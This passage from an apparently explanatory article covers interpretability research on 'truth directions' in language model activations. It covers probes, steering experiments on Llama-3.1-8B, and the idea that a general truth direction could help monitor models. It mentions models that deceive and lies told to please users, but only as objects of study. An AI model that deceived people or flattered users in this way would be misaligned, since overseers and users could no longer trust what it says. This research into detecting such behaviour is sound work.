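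In the secret-bit game, the prompt states the bit, so a probe with a perfect score may just be reading a copy of the input that the model has kept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore makes no claim about whether the model uses what the probe reads.

To test whether a model uses what a probe tracks as a belief, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as it would if the belief had changed. For example, if a model chooses an umbrella to stay dry, making it represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false should affect its choice. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this is harder to check than whether a model represents grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. A model trying to deceive someone also needs accurate beliefs, but it will use them differently. Marks and Tegmark's interventions meet part of this standard,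 although a direction learned from probable and improbable text also had a large effect.

Ying and colleagues found a truth direction that was easy to read from the model's activations, but shifting the activations along it didn't improve the model's answers. They trained on several kinds of truth and on lies told to please a user, and obtained one general direction and narrower ones that each worked for a single kind of data. They then shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along each direction while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type.

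On average, shifts along the narrower directions raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%, while shifts along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction may have done badly on factual questions because it also reflected lies told to please users. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones influence the model's answers. The general direction could then be useful for monitoring a model without affecting what it says.
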